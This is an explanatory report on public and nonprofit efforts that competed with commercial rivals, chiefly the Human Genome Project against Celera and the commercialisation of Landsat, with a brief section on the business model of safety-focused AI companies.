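# Public and nonprofit research efforts that competed with well-funded commercial rivals

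## What it means for a public or nonprofit project to compete with a company

Public bodies, charities and volunteers sometimes build the same thing a company is building or selling. Publicly funded laboratories sequenced the human genome while a company, Celera Genomics, did the same work to sell access to the result. The US government runs the Landsat satellites, which record images of the land surface, and commercial operators sell such images too. Volunteers started the Linux operating system when most personal computers ran Microsoft software. The nonprofit service Let's Encrypt gives away the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website, while other firms charge for them.

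The mission-driven organisations in this report are public bodies, charities, volunteer projects or companies whose stated purpose ranks above profit. Not all were small or poor, and in genome sequencing and satellite imaging the public side had more to spend than the company it competed with. The economics of the product often let these organisations give it away, which sets them apart from their commercial rivals.

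### Why a company charges for what a public funder can give away

A public good is something that one person can use without using it up, and that is hard to stop others from using. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the first half of this definition in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959, according to *Public Goods* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A satellite image meets the first condition, since a farmer who studies a picture of a valley leaves it intact for a geologist. So does a gene sequence, which is only a record of the order of chemical letters in a stretch of DNA.

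The second condition depends on law and technology more than on the thing itself. Radio was once open to anyone with a receiver, until digital broadcasting made it practical to lock out people who had not paid. A sequence on an open server is a public good. The same sequence behind a password is what economists call a club good, like a seat in a half-empty cinema. (Usage varies: CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, treats the first condition as the one that matters and calls club goods "excludable public goods".)

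Markets tend to produce too few public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people and a radio station, but the same numbers can be applied to a sequence. Suppose a sequence costs 150 to produce and two drug companies would each gain 100 from having it. The work is worth doing because their combined gain is 200, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if only one pays, it loses 50 while the other gains 100 for free. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so the sequence is never produced.

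A third company can get round this by restricting access. It produces the sequence, keeps it in a closed database, charges each customer 80 and collects 160. This works only while customers can't pass the file on, because one who can will undercut the seller. Celera was in this position. In the annual report it shared with its sister business Applied Biosystems, a maker of sequencing machines, Celera expected its income to come from subscriptions, services and research partnerships. It also worried that other firms would resell the data it had made public. It could not afford to give up subscribers, since its revenue in the year to June 2001 was $89.4 million, as The Pharma Letter's *Celera losses deepen in fiscal 2001* (2001) reported, against $164.7 million of spending on research and development.

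Restricting access to those who pay also wastes value. If a sequence is worth 30 to a laboratory but the price is 80, the laboratory goes without it, even though another copy would have cost almost nothing. Nobody, including the seller, gains the lost 30. Loomis, Koontz and colleagues (2015), in *Valuing geospatial information*, estimated this loss for Landsat. Established American users valued an image at $912 on average, yet a charge of only $100 would have destroyed $37.5 million of value a year, because many other uses are worth less than $100. Straub, Koontz and Loomis (2019), in *Economic valuation of Landsat imagery*, thought it reasonable to expect more than half of users to decline to pay. The 2015 estimate relies on what people said in a survey they would pay, not on what they actually paid, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

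A funder that has already covered a project's cost from taxes or donations does not need to restrict the results to paying customers. Landsat 6 was to cost the US government about $220 million. At the going price of $4,400 an image, the operator would have had to sell 50,000 images to recover that cost, and *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that five years of sales would not be enough. A government can fund such a satellite because it considers the maps worth the money, but a private owner cannot run one for long without help. The office's earlier report, *Remote Sensing and the Private Sector* (1984), warned that an owner obliged to supply all the public benefits would probably need a large federal subsidy.

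The distinction between companies that charge for data and public projects that give it away is not absolute. A company can charge only some users, as Celera did when it let non-commercial users search its version of the genome for free on its website. Such arrangements are hard to enforce because, as participants at a workshop on Landsat prices pointed out, a university researcher entitled to low-priced data may also consult for an oil company. Companies sometimes pay for open data themselves. *The science commons in health research* (Cook-Deegan, 2006) describes established firms that funded free genetic data so that start-ups could not restrict access to what the older firms needed. Public funders also sometimes charge, and according to NASA's *Open Data*, Landsat users paid from 1972 until 2008. A legislature can also stop funding a project altogether, whereas having many subscribers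 spreads the risk of losing income without eliminating it.

### Three different goals

A mission-driven organisation that competes with a company may have any of three goals, and achieving one is little evidence that it has achieved the others. These contests therefore don't necessarily have a single winner, though people often describe them as races.

A public or nonprofit project may want to beat a company to a result. In the race to sequence the human genome, finishing first mattered less than the headlines suggested. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the public and private efforts pushed each other along, producing the first reference genome sooner and with more data than either could have managed alone. That judgement was made in hindsight and can't be tested. If it is right, a project can speed up the science even if it loses the race.

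A public or nonprofit project may want to keep a result free to use. This goal was central to Landsat's history, although the United States had no rivals in the field at the start. Material is proprietary when legal or contractual limits govern who may use, copy or change it, and in the public domain when anyone may use, copy and build on it without permission. Much material is free to read but not in the public domain. Anyone can look up a patent, for instance, but using the invention requires the owner's permission. Cook-Deegan notes that the same can hold for DNA sequences in GenBank, a free public database, and cites a count of more than 4,000 human sequences covered by claims in US patents. He also warns against drawing too sharp a line between public and proprietary work. His own group built a free database of DNA patents with the help of a commercial one that cost several thousand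 dollars a year, which he was happy to pay.

The last goal, changing how a whole industry behaves, is the most ambitious and the hardest to verify. It can mean changing a norm or a technical standard. A norm is a practice, written or not, that firms expect of one another. A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. Web encryption involves both. The specification for a secure connection is a standard, and a browser that departs from it fails to connect. The expectation that every website will encrypt its traffic is a norm, and it took hold many years after the standard. A site that ignores the norm can still load, though the browser may show a warning.

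Unlike a standard, which largely enforces itself, a norm depends on people who care about keeping it. In 1996 the major sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed to release their data daily. Craig Venter, who would later lead Celera, was there at the start but left before the agreement. According to Cook-Deegan, this allowed him to repudiate the rules later. The norm bound the laboratories that had made it, and their funders could hold them to it, but it did not bind a company that made its money differently.

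### The means of competing

A public or nonprofit project can compete most directly by publishing its data early and for free, so that a rival has less to sell. Few customers will pay for a raw DNA sequence that is already on a public server, though they may still pay for tools to search it.

Licences apply later, to people who already have the result. Linux has a copyleft licence, which lets anyone copy and change the software but requires modified versions, when distributed, to carry the same freedoms. A company can therefore sell products built on Linux, but it cannot distribute an improved version of Linux and keep the improvements closed.

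Some products can't simply be finished and posted online. Web certificates expire and need renewing, so Let's Encrypt competes by running a free service that needs funding every year. With vaccines, governments and charities have usually worked through companies more than they have competed with them. They pay part of the development cost, or promise to buy the product at an agreed price, so that the work becomes worthwhile for a manufacturer that would otherwise have stayed out.

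Finally, an organisation can write rules for its own conduct and try to get rivals to adopt them. This costs little and doesn't require giving a product away, so it appeals to an organisation that has to sell something. But it depends more than the other approaches on what rivals choose to do.

### The cases, and who had more money

The public project spent more on sequencing the human genome than Celera, its commercial rival, though accounts tend to describe a modest public effort competing with a rich company. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the public draft cost about $300 million worldwide between April 1999 and June 2000. Celera spent $148.6 million on research and development in the year to June 2000 and $43.7 million the year before, a total of $192.3 million.

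The public project's figure leaves out earlier work on mapping the chromosomes, which probably cost hundreds of millions more, and Celera's leaves out the value of the public data that it combined with its own at no charge. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page gives a larger total for the American project, $360.6 million in fiscal 2000, but that programme also paid for work on mice and yeast, new technology and research on ethics, so the total is not closely comparable to Celera's spending. Celera had money in reserve. It sought about $300 million from investors in early 2000 and, as Pihl-Carey reported in the trade press, raised $855 million.

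Companies spent more on genomics as a whole than governments and nonprofits did. Cook-Deegan's survey for 2000 put government and nonprofit funding at $1,653 million. Specialised genomics firms spent $2,061 million, and established drug and biotechnology companies spent about $900 million, though this last figure is a rough projection. Private spending was therefore nearly twice government and nonprofit funding, and it was spread over dozens of firms with different aims.

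Where the money column of the table names a side but gives no figures, the funding gap was so wide that it was clear without financial accounts. For example, Linux began as a student's spare-time project when Microsoft was already a huge company.

| Case | Public or nonprofit side | Commercial side | Who had more money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 1998–2003 | Human Genome Project, funded by governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity | Celera | Public side for the draft: about $300m, against at most $192m at Celera by June 2000. Companies across the field in 2000: about $3.0bn against $1.7bn | Finished sequence free to all |
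| Landsat images, 1972– | US government | EOSAT, the contractor that ran Landsat from 1985 to 2001; SPOT Image of France | Government, which paid for most of Landsat 6 (about $220m) when EOSAT's sales could not | Sold for decades, free since 2008 |
| Linux, 1991– | Volunteers, later joined by company staff | Microsoft; sellers of Unix systems | Companies | Dominant on servers, minor on desktops |
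| Firefox browser, 2004– | Mozilla | Microsoft, later Google | Companies | Won a large share of users, then lost most of it |
| Signal messenger, 2014– | Nonprofit developers | WhatsApp and other messaging services | Companies | WhatsApp adopted its encryption; Signal stayed far smaller |
| Let's Encrypt, 2015– | Internet Security Research Group | Sellers of web certificates | Companies | Free certificates became commonplace |
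| Vaccines for poorer countries, 2000– | Governments, charities and Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines | Vaccine manufacturers | Varies by vaccine | Mostly partnership, with public money and private factories |
| Fully open AI models, 2022– | Publicly or charitably funded research groups | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Companies | Free to study and reuse, but less capable than the best commercial models |

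### Companies that say safety is their purpose

Some companies that build advanced AI say that reducing its risks is a main reason they exist. The best known are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. They are only partly mission-driven organisations.

An AI laboratory that works on safety resembles a public project in its purpose. If it finds a way to make powerful AI less likely to cause a disaster, everyone benefits, including its competitors and people who never buy anything from it. That makes the benefit a public good in the strict sense, like national defence. Customers will not pay its full value, for the same reason that the two drug companies did not produce the sequence.

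These companies sell access to models, and their strongest models are proprietary. Their investors expect a return, so they have to restrict access, and in this respect they look more like Celera than the Human Genome Project. They have largely given up on keeping their main product free to use. Their claim to serve a mission rests mostly on the hope of changing how the rest of the industry behaves. They seek that influence by trying to stay among the leaders, which takes still more revenue and investment.

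A company's legal form does not settle whether it puts a public purpose ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests but need not rank it above profit. While safety measures also help sales, outsiders may not be able to tell which the company puts first. They learn this only when a safety measure would require it to give up a product launch or a large customer.

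## Publishing before a rival can restrict access: the human genome, 1996 to 2003

The Human Genome Project competed with Celera mainly by putting its sequence online as its laboratories produced it, long before any journal article appeared. The laboratories had agreed on this rule, which came from researchers who studied a worm, two years before Celera existed.

### A rule borrowed from worm research

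In February 1996 about fifty scientists and administrators met at a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, 99% of which was still unsequenced. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the meeting from its transcript, handwritten notes and interviews. John Sulston, director of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed that large laboratories automatically release every assembly longer than 1,000 bases, "preferably daily". An assembly is a stretch of sequence that software pieces together from shorter readings, and 1,000 bases was the shortest length Sulston and Waterston thought likely to be accurate. The laboratories would post these rough assemblies on their own websites and send finished sequence straight to the public databases.

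The group also agreed that raw sequence, whose function was still unknown, should not be patented. Francis Collins, who led the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote this down at the meeting, although the best-known text of what became the Bermuda Principles left it out. Publishing the sequence did much to prevent such patents anyway, because a patent must cover something new and a sequence is no longer new once it is online. A company that discovers what a gene does can still patent a test or drug based on it, and the Bermuda delegates wanted companies to do so.

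Sulston and Waterston had shared data this way for years while studying the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 1983 Sulston set out to map the worm's genome by putting overlapping fragments of its DNA in order. One or two laboratories could order the fragments, but matching them to known genes required the whole field, which had about 100 laboratories by the late 1980s. So he sent the map out while he was still making it, at first on magnetic tape and often a month or more late. He and Waterston initially held back unfinished sequence because it had too many errors. By 1994 better software had made the rough assemblies good enough to share, and within about a year they were posting them online. Nobody gave up much money by sharing, because there was no market for products made from worm genes, such as worm insulin.

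Because human genes could be worth a great deal, the habit of posting sequence daily gained new uses. It showed each centre what the others were doing, so that two centres didn't sequence the same region, and it stopped the largest centres from exploiting a private head start. It also blocked patents on raw sequence.

### Objections, and the money behind the rule

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, disliked the idea of nightly release so much that he boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data and had no plans to patent anything, but he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working properly. He told Waterston that the meeting had turned a technical question into a moral one. Craig Venter, who then ran a nonprofit sequencing institute, and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that scientists should be wary of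 releasing results that no one had properly checked. They didn't mind some centres choosing nightly release, but they objected to imposing it on all. One delegate at the meeting admitted worrying that everybody would see each failure as it happened.

Sulston replied that the nightly files were a "prerelease" with a warning that they were unfinished, that people could ignore them, and that they would not make the finished sequence any worse. Academic and commercial groups had already made good use of rough data from the region around *BRCA2*, a breast cancer gene. His reply fairly answers the worry about careless users, but it doesn't explain why the release interval had to be a day when it was a month for the mouse project and three months for a plant genome project.

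In practice, centres often took longer than a day to release their data. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre itself was updating its files weekly, and in 1997 technical problems meant some centres were releasing data only quarterly. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that the important thing was to release the data before publication. The critics were probably right that 24 hours was arbitrary, but a short, definite deadline lets anyone see who is missing it. One American administrator later described the sanction as "punishment by public humiliation".

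The agreement was also less solid than its reputation suggests. The delegates voted by a show of hands, and the official report called the result unanimous. But Collins's notes contain both "endorsed unanimously" and "I think we agreed", and Olson doubted that even a majority was in favour. Accounts also differ on how long Venter stayed. Several participants remember him leaving early, another insists he stayed to the end, and Venter himself could not remember.

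Most of the people at the meeting had no authority to bind their funders. The rule took hold because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH could not simply forbid patents, since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives American universities first claim to inventions they make with federal money. Instead, it warned that it would watch for patent applications covering large blocks of raw sequence, and its grantees seem to have avoided filing them.

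Other countries needed more pressure to release data early. In the United States an inventor had a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many countries offered no such grace period, so their scientists could lose patents on real discoveries by releasing data early. Germany's research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave eight companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the US Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was, by definition, not taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could publish at once.

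The ministry complied for its human sequencing laboratories by early 1998 but kept the old rule for others until 2004. It later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' head start. Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and also complied, through an unwritten understanding that left its official policy unchanged. China had to accept daily release to join in 1999.

### Why drug companies paid for free data

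Some large drug companies had begun funding freely available sequence data before the Bermuda meeting. In the early 1990s two young firms, Incyte and Human Genome Sciences, were collecting short fragments of active genes and applying for patents on them. A fragment is enough to identify a gene, and a broad patent on a fragment might cover drugs that somebody else developed later. Human Genome Sciences had also given SmithKline Beecham, a competitor of Merck, exclusive rights to some uses of its data.

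Merck responded in 1994 by announcing the Merck Gene Index. Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis sequenced gene fragments for the project and placed the results in the public database GenBank within 48 hours, without giving Merck early access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

Merck made its money from patents on medicines, and gene sequences were a raw material for developing new drugs. Without free access to sequences, a company screening compounds against a hundred genes might need a hundred licences, some from competitors. Free access removed that cost for Merck's rivals too, but Merck still had its chemists, clinical trials and sales force, which were much harder to copy. A company can benefit from funding a public good alone when its own gain exceeds the total cost, so Merck did not need anyone else to contribute.

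In April 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust formed the SNP Consortium to share the cost of cataloguing SNPs, the single-letter differences between one person's DNA and another's, which help researchers trace inherited disease. The members all needed such a map and could have gained little from each owning a tenth of it. The budget was about $45 million, of which each company paid roughly $3 million, and the target was 300,000 SNPs. By February 2001, the consortium and the public genome project had together published a map of 1.4 million.

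These companies accepted patents, but they wanted material to remain free up to the stage at which they made their own money. In human genetics, the public laboratories wanted to draw the line between free and proprietary material in nearly the same place.

### Celera's launch and the rush to a draft

Venter announced the company that became Celera in May 1998. Its funding came from Perkin-Elmer, the instrument maker that owned Applied Biosystems. Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, a memoir of the project, put the amount at $300 million or more. Celera planned to sequence the genome in three years with 230 of Applied Biosystems' new machines. It also planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent 200 to 300 genes and release its sequence to the public every three months.

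The leaders of the public project could not see how Celera would make money from data it was publishing, and suspected that its promise of quarterly releases would not last. Venter pointed out that Celera did not have to release anything. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes him as saying, "Quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never." Some of the public laboratories had released data no faster than that the year before, but Celera's shareholders had good reason to prefer that the company release nothing.

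The more immediate danger was political. Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. *The New York Times* asked why Congress should keep paying for something a company would finish first. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, did not depend on Congress. Sulston and Michael Morgan, a senior official at the Trust, were already preparing a request to raise the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third, and Morgan feared that Celera's announcement would lead to its rejection. The Trust's governors approved the request that same week, bringing their total commitment to about £205 million.

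The two sides also disagreed about method. Machines could read only about 500 bases of a chromosome at a time, so software had to join readings whose ends overlapped. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to doing a jigsaw. The pieces are hard to place because many look alike. About half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, compared with about 2% of bacterial DNA.

The public project cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases, worked out their order along the chromosomes, and then sequenced and assembled each piece separately. Celera planned to skip the ordering step and assemble the entire genome at once, a method known as whole-genome shotgun sequencing. To span the repeats, it read both ends of fragments of known length (2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 bases). Each pair of reads identified two places in the genome that were that far apart, even when the sequence between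 them was unresolved.

Venter predicted fewer than 5,000 gaps. Olson predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, too many to place on the chromosomes.

In February 1999 the five largest public centres met in Houston, where Collins proposed to produce a rough draft of the whole genome in little more than a year. Waterston was unconvinced. The laboratories had finished about 15% of the sequence, and he expected their existing approach could finish about half by the end of 2000. Sulston supported the draft, partly because biologists could use it and partly because publishing it would prevent anyone from patenting the sequence itself. Sulston recalls that Waterston had changed his mind by the end of the day.

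Under the new plan, the NIH gave three centres $81.6 million over ten months and left out five smaller ones that had taken part in its pilot programme. The foreign laboratories were furious. Rosenthal, who had risked his career by fighting his own government over the Bermuda Principles, complained that the announcement made him and his colleagues look unnecessary.

In these months, the public side spent about $300 million on the draft, while Celera spent at most $192 million, some of it on sequencing the fruit fly genome as a trial. The public laboratories still felt poor, and individually they were. The largest of the three NIH awards was $34.9 million, and the laboratory that received it had to keep pace with a company spending several times as much.

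Much of the money on both sides went to Applied Biosystems, which Perkin-Elmer owned. The public centres also needed the new sequencing machines, which cost $300,000 each, and most of them bought from Applied Biosystems. Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, Tony White, later said that launching Celera had "set off an arms race". The company's instruments business reported more than $1 billion of sales in the following year.

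By early 2000 the two sides had tried and failed to negotiate a merger of their data, largely because they disagreed over how long Celera could control commercial use of the combined sequence. On 14 March President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, jointly declared that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw data on the human genome. They did not name Celera or change any law, and they endorsed patents on gene-based inventions. Investors still sold, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. The company had already raised $855 million, so the fall did little immediate harm to its sequencing.

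Meanwhile, nobody had managed to assemble the public project's draft. David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Gitschier in *Life, the Universe, and Everything* that two separate attempts were failing. Jim Kent, a graduate student working with him, wrote thousands of lines of code to do the job, typing so much that he had to ice his wrists. The project cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but its final step depended on a student who had no funding for it.

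On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their results together in Washington, in a tie that Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy had brokered. Neither had a complete genome. The public project had put fragments covering 97% of the genome in order and sequenced more than 85% of them to varying standards, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. The article also quoted a critic who called the timing "wholly arbitrary".

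### How much of Celera's genome was Celera's own

The two teams published their papers in the same week of February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Weitzman's *The Celera paper* reports that Celera's sequencing took only nine months, using 300 machines. But Celera had combined its own data with data downloaded from the public project, and three of the public project's leaders thought this invalidated Celera's main claims.

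In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera's analysis had relied on the public project's data. Celera had read each base of the genome 5.1 times on average and the public project 7.5 times, so about 60% of the sequence data in Celera's analysis was public. The public project had also supplied the maps that Celera used to place its results on the chromosomes. Celera's paper contained no assembly of the company's data alone, so nobody could judge from it whether the company's method worked.

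Their subtler complaint was about how Celera prepared the public data. Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial readings of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by half, so that every base appeared twice. These evenly spaced readings missed none of the sequence, whereas real readings fall at random and leave gaps. If each base is read *c* times on average, random readings miss a share of about e<sup>−c</sup>, or 14% at twofold coverage. Waterston and his co-authors suspected that Celera's software had simply put the public project's own assemblies back together, and they tested this on human chromosome 22.

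Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera within weeks in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They objected that chromosome 22 was a misleading test, because it makes up only 1% of the genome and its sequence was already finished. Celera, by contrast, had used 677,708 separate fragments, most of them 6,000 to 8,000 bases long and some of them wrongly assembled. Software that handles such fragments has to allow imperfect matches, which leads to errors in telling one repeat from another. Myers and his co-authors reran the simulation under these conditions.

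| Simulated data | Run by | Half of the resulting sequence lay in pieces of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, random readings, twofold | Waterston and colleagues | about 2,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, random readings, fivefold | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced readings, twofold | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 bases |
| The same, with exact matches required | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 bases |
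| The same, with 94% matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22 mixed with the rest of the public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 bases |
| All the public data | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 bases |

Celera's test of the shredding is the better one because it used the rough data that had gone into the analysis. In that test, 677,708 pieces went in and about 2.1 million came out. The software seems to have recovered many of the public fragments more or less whole, but it could not have got the long-range order from them. Myers and colleagues said the order came from Celera's 27 million paired readings, and they had some evidence for this. Half of Celera's sequence lay in linked groups of pieces more than 3.56 million bases long, against 0.27 million for the public draft, and about 15% of the combined sequence appeared in only one of the two versions.

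The reply does not refute the larger complaint, because Celera's genome, though different from the public project's, was not independent of it. Myers and his co-authors conceded that neither of Celera's two published assemblies was a completely "pure" use of its method. For one of the assemblies, Celera sorted its readings into regions that the public project had already mapped, and it based all of its biological findings on that version.

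Celera could download the public project's data each night, as anyone could. The public laboratories could have used Celera's data only by promising not to redistribute it, which would have defeated their purpose, as the Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* pointed out. Other researchers had to buy access to Celera's database, according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*, a 2002 review. Because Celera had both sets of data and the public project had only its own, every comparison of the two drafts was a little unfair to the public side.

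Early publication made Celera's product less valuable but also cheaper to produce. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* reports that the company admitted to using public data to save time and about $60 million, though it maintained that its original plan would have worked. Venter had based his forecast on reading the genome ten times over, and Celera stopped at about half that. Waterston and colleagues rightly took Celera's use of their data as proof that openness speeds up science, but this may be a drawback for a public funder that wants to hold back a commercial rival.

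The public project announced the finished sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of its original deadline. It had closed most of the gaps and reduced the error rate to at most one base in 10,000, slow work that Celera had not attempted. Anyone could also use the finished sequence to check the early drafts for errors.

*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) compared the finished sequence with a version that Celera had assembled in December 2001, after improving its software on the mouse genome. Celera's version used its own readings plus 104,000 pairs of readings from public sources, less than 1% of all pairs. It agreed with the finished sequence on the order and direction of 97% of the material and contained 92.7% of the bases. It was divided into 4,940 linked groups, far fewer than Olson had feared, but these contained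 more than 200,000 small gaps, far more than Venter had forecast. Long duplicated regions remained a weakness.

Celera's new assembly showed that the method worked for a draft of the human genome, and that the Sanger Institute had been too quick to say in 2001 that it had failed. In The Scientist's *Celera defends human sequence*, Venter said he hoped the result would put an end to "all this whining". But Celera produced the assembly ten months after the 2001 paper came out, so the result could not show that the paper had been independent.

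Celera kept selling subscriptions after the free sequence appeared because customers were also paying for its software, its better ordering of the sequence, and other genomes such as the mouse. But the public version kept improving and remained free. Venter left in January 2002, as Celera turned towards developing drugs, and in 2005 the company closed the subscription business and gave its human, mouse and rat sequence to GenBank. By then, its terms had restricted access to some human genes for a couple of years. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that this had reduced subsequent research and products based on those genes by 20% to 30%.

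### Whether competition sped up the sequencing

The public project changed its deadlines twice in the ten months after Celera's launch.

| Plan | Draft due | Finished sequence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | End of 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The timing suggests that the public project sped up because of Celera, and the people involved were open about their reasons. When Collins apologised to the foreign laboratories in May 1999 for leaving them out of the planning, he told them that Celera was about to declare the genome complete and that some in Congress wanted to shut the public effort down. The Sanger Centre had to treble its output in less than a year. Sulston had good reason to play down Celera's contribution, yet he describes the pressure in detail and says that centres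 that did not care about beating Celera had to keep up with those that did, or lose parts of the genome to them.

Some of the acceleration would have happened without Celera. The Wellcome Trust was already considering the Sanger Centre's expansion when the company appeared. Waterston and Sulston had proposed a quick draft in 1994 and 1995, without success, and by early 1996 they thought small improvements in existing methods would be enough to finish before 2005. Demand from the public laboratories had also helped bring about the faster machines, and Applied Biosystems was not the only company making them. With the same money and machines, a project without a rival would still have sped up after 1998, though it might not have got the money so soon.

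Competition from Celera seems to have sped up the public draft of the genome considerably. The public project had no official plan for a draft before May 1998, and its centres probably would not have reorganised so drastically without a competitor. A reasonable guess is that the competition saved a year or more, though this cannot be tested.

The case is weaker for the finished genome, which researchers went on to use as their reference. Waterston had expected the old approach to finish about half of the sequence by the end of 2000. In February 2001, when the draft was published, the Sanger Institute put the finished share at 35%. His forecast may have been optimistic, but the laboratories had moved effort from finishing to drafting, and they later had to close the gaps. The genome was finished two years before the original deadline, so competition from Celera could have sped it up by two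 years at most, and some of that gain would have come without Celera.

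## Selling a public service and taking it back: satellite images and positioning

A record of the Earth's surface needs constant new images and replacement satellites, whereas the human genome sequence could be stored at little cost once laboratories had produced it. Landsat, the American programme that has taken such images since 1972, began as a public service, passed to a company in 1985, returned to government under a 1992 law and has been free to use since 2008. Its history comes close to a test of one service under different owners, but the comparison is rough because sensors, computers and foreign competitors changed over the same years.

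### Why the government tried to sell Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat satellites, and the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's mapping and earth-science agency, sold the images for roughly the cost of copying them. In the 1970s a digital tape cost $200 and a photograph between $8 and $50. Sales came to about $3 million a year, according to Draeger, Holm and colleagues in *The Availability of Landsat Data*.

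The Carter administration thought Landsat could become a business. In 1979 it decided to move the program to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the weather satellites, and later to private operators. NOAA's planners expected that raising prices five- to tenfold would eventually bring in $30 million to $40 million a year, and they thought $140 million was possible by 2000. But Landsat sales by all the world's ground stations peaked in 1991 at about $24 million.

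The Reagan administration wanted to sell sooner, and to sell the weather satellites as well. Foreign governments that had exchanged weather data with the United States for free warned that they would start charging, and Congress blocked the sale of the weather satellites. Landsat had fewer defenders. Williamson's history of the policy, *The Landsat Legacy*, recounts that the Commerce Department commissioned three studies of privatisation and none supported it. Landsat's supporters in Congress accepted privatisation anyway, partly because they feared that the administration would otherwise shut the programme down. The Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 set the terms, and in October 1985 the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT), a new firm formed by RCA and Hughes Aircraft, took over Landsat.

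### A private operator that needed public money

Nobody expected EOSAT to pay for new satellites from its sales alone. The government promised $250 million towards Landsat 6 and Landsat 7, and EOSAT was to add some of its own capital. The government also agreed to pay for both launches and for running the two satellites already in orbit, according to Normand's report for Congress, *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program* (2021).

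The administration then declined to pay the amount it had agreed to. After several years of argument, the revised contract covered only Landsat 6. Landsat nearly closed several times for lack of a few million dollars. In 1989 NOAA had no money left to operate the satellites and told EOSAT to turn them off. They stayed on only because users and Congress protested and the vice president intervened.

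Running the system cost an estimated $25 million to $40 million a year. Williamson reports that sales could recover only about $10 million of that, so no revenue was left to pay for a new satellite.

The federal government was the largest customer for Landsat images, but its use was spread across many departments, and none would commit enough money to keep the satellites running. NOAA was responsible for paying for them but had no use of its own for images of land. It did need weather satellites, so those had a committed funder, which Landsat lacked.

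EOSAT also had less freedom than an ordinary company. Because taxpayers had paid for the system, the 1984 act required EOSAT to offer unprocessed images to everyone on the same terms. This made it difficult to charge an oil company more than a university, as a seller with high fixed costs would normally do. Buyers also hesitated to spend money on staff and computers for data that might stop coming.

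Foreign competition is a weaker explanation. France's SPOT satellite, launched in 1986, took sharper pictures, and EOSAT blamed subsidised foreign systems for some of its lost business. But both companies' sales grew in the following years, and Williamson credits SPOT's aggressive salesmanship with enlarging the market. The French space agency supported SPOT's development, so SPOT did not prove that sales could pay for satellites either.

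### Who raised the price

Before EOSAT took over, NOAA had set prices of about $650 for one image product and $4,400 for another. This history is often told as if the price of a single product rose from the first figure to the second under commercialisation.

The $650 price was for a tape from Landsat's older sensor, which recorded 80-metre squares of ground in four bands of light. The $4,400 price was for a tape from the newer sensor on Landsat 4 and 5, which recorded 30-metre squares in seven bands. The prices in the table come from Draeger and colleagues, except those in the last two rows, which come from Normand.

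| Year | Seller | Tape or file, older sensor | Tape or file, newer sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | USGS | $200 | Not yet in orbit |
| 1982 | NOAA | $650 | $2,800 |
| 1985 | NOAA | $730 | $4,400 |
| 1985 | EOSAT | $660 | $3,300 |
| 1990 | EOSAT | $1,000 | $3,960 |
| 1997 | EOSAT | No longer its exclusive product | $4,400 |
| 1997 | USGS | $200 | $425, for government-affiliated users or data over ten years old |
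| 1999–2008 | USGS | | About $600 |
| Since 2008 | USGS | Free | Free |

The National Research Council's *Toward New Partnerships In Remote Sensing* (2002) adds that the price of a tape and the amount of data on it both grew sevenfold, so the cost of a given amount of data hardly changed. But a university that needed only one image of a small area still had to pay the higher price. The price of photographs, the cheaper option, rose much more steeply. A large colour print from the older sensor cost $50 in 1980 and $1,000 in 1990, and most of that increase came under EOSAT.

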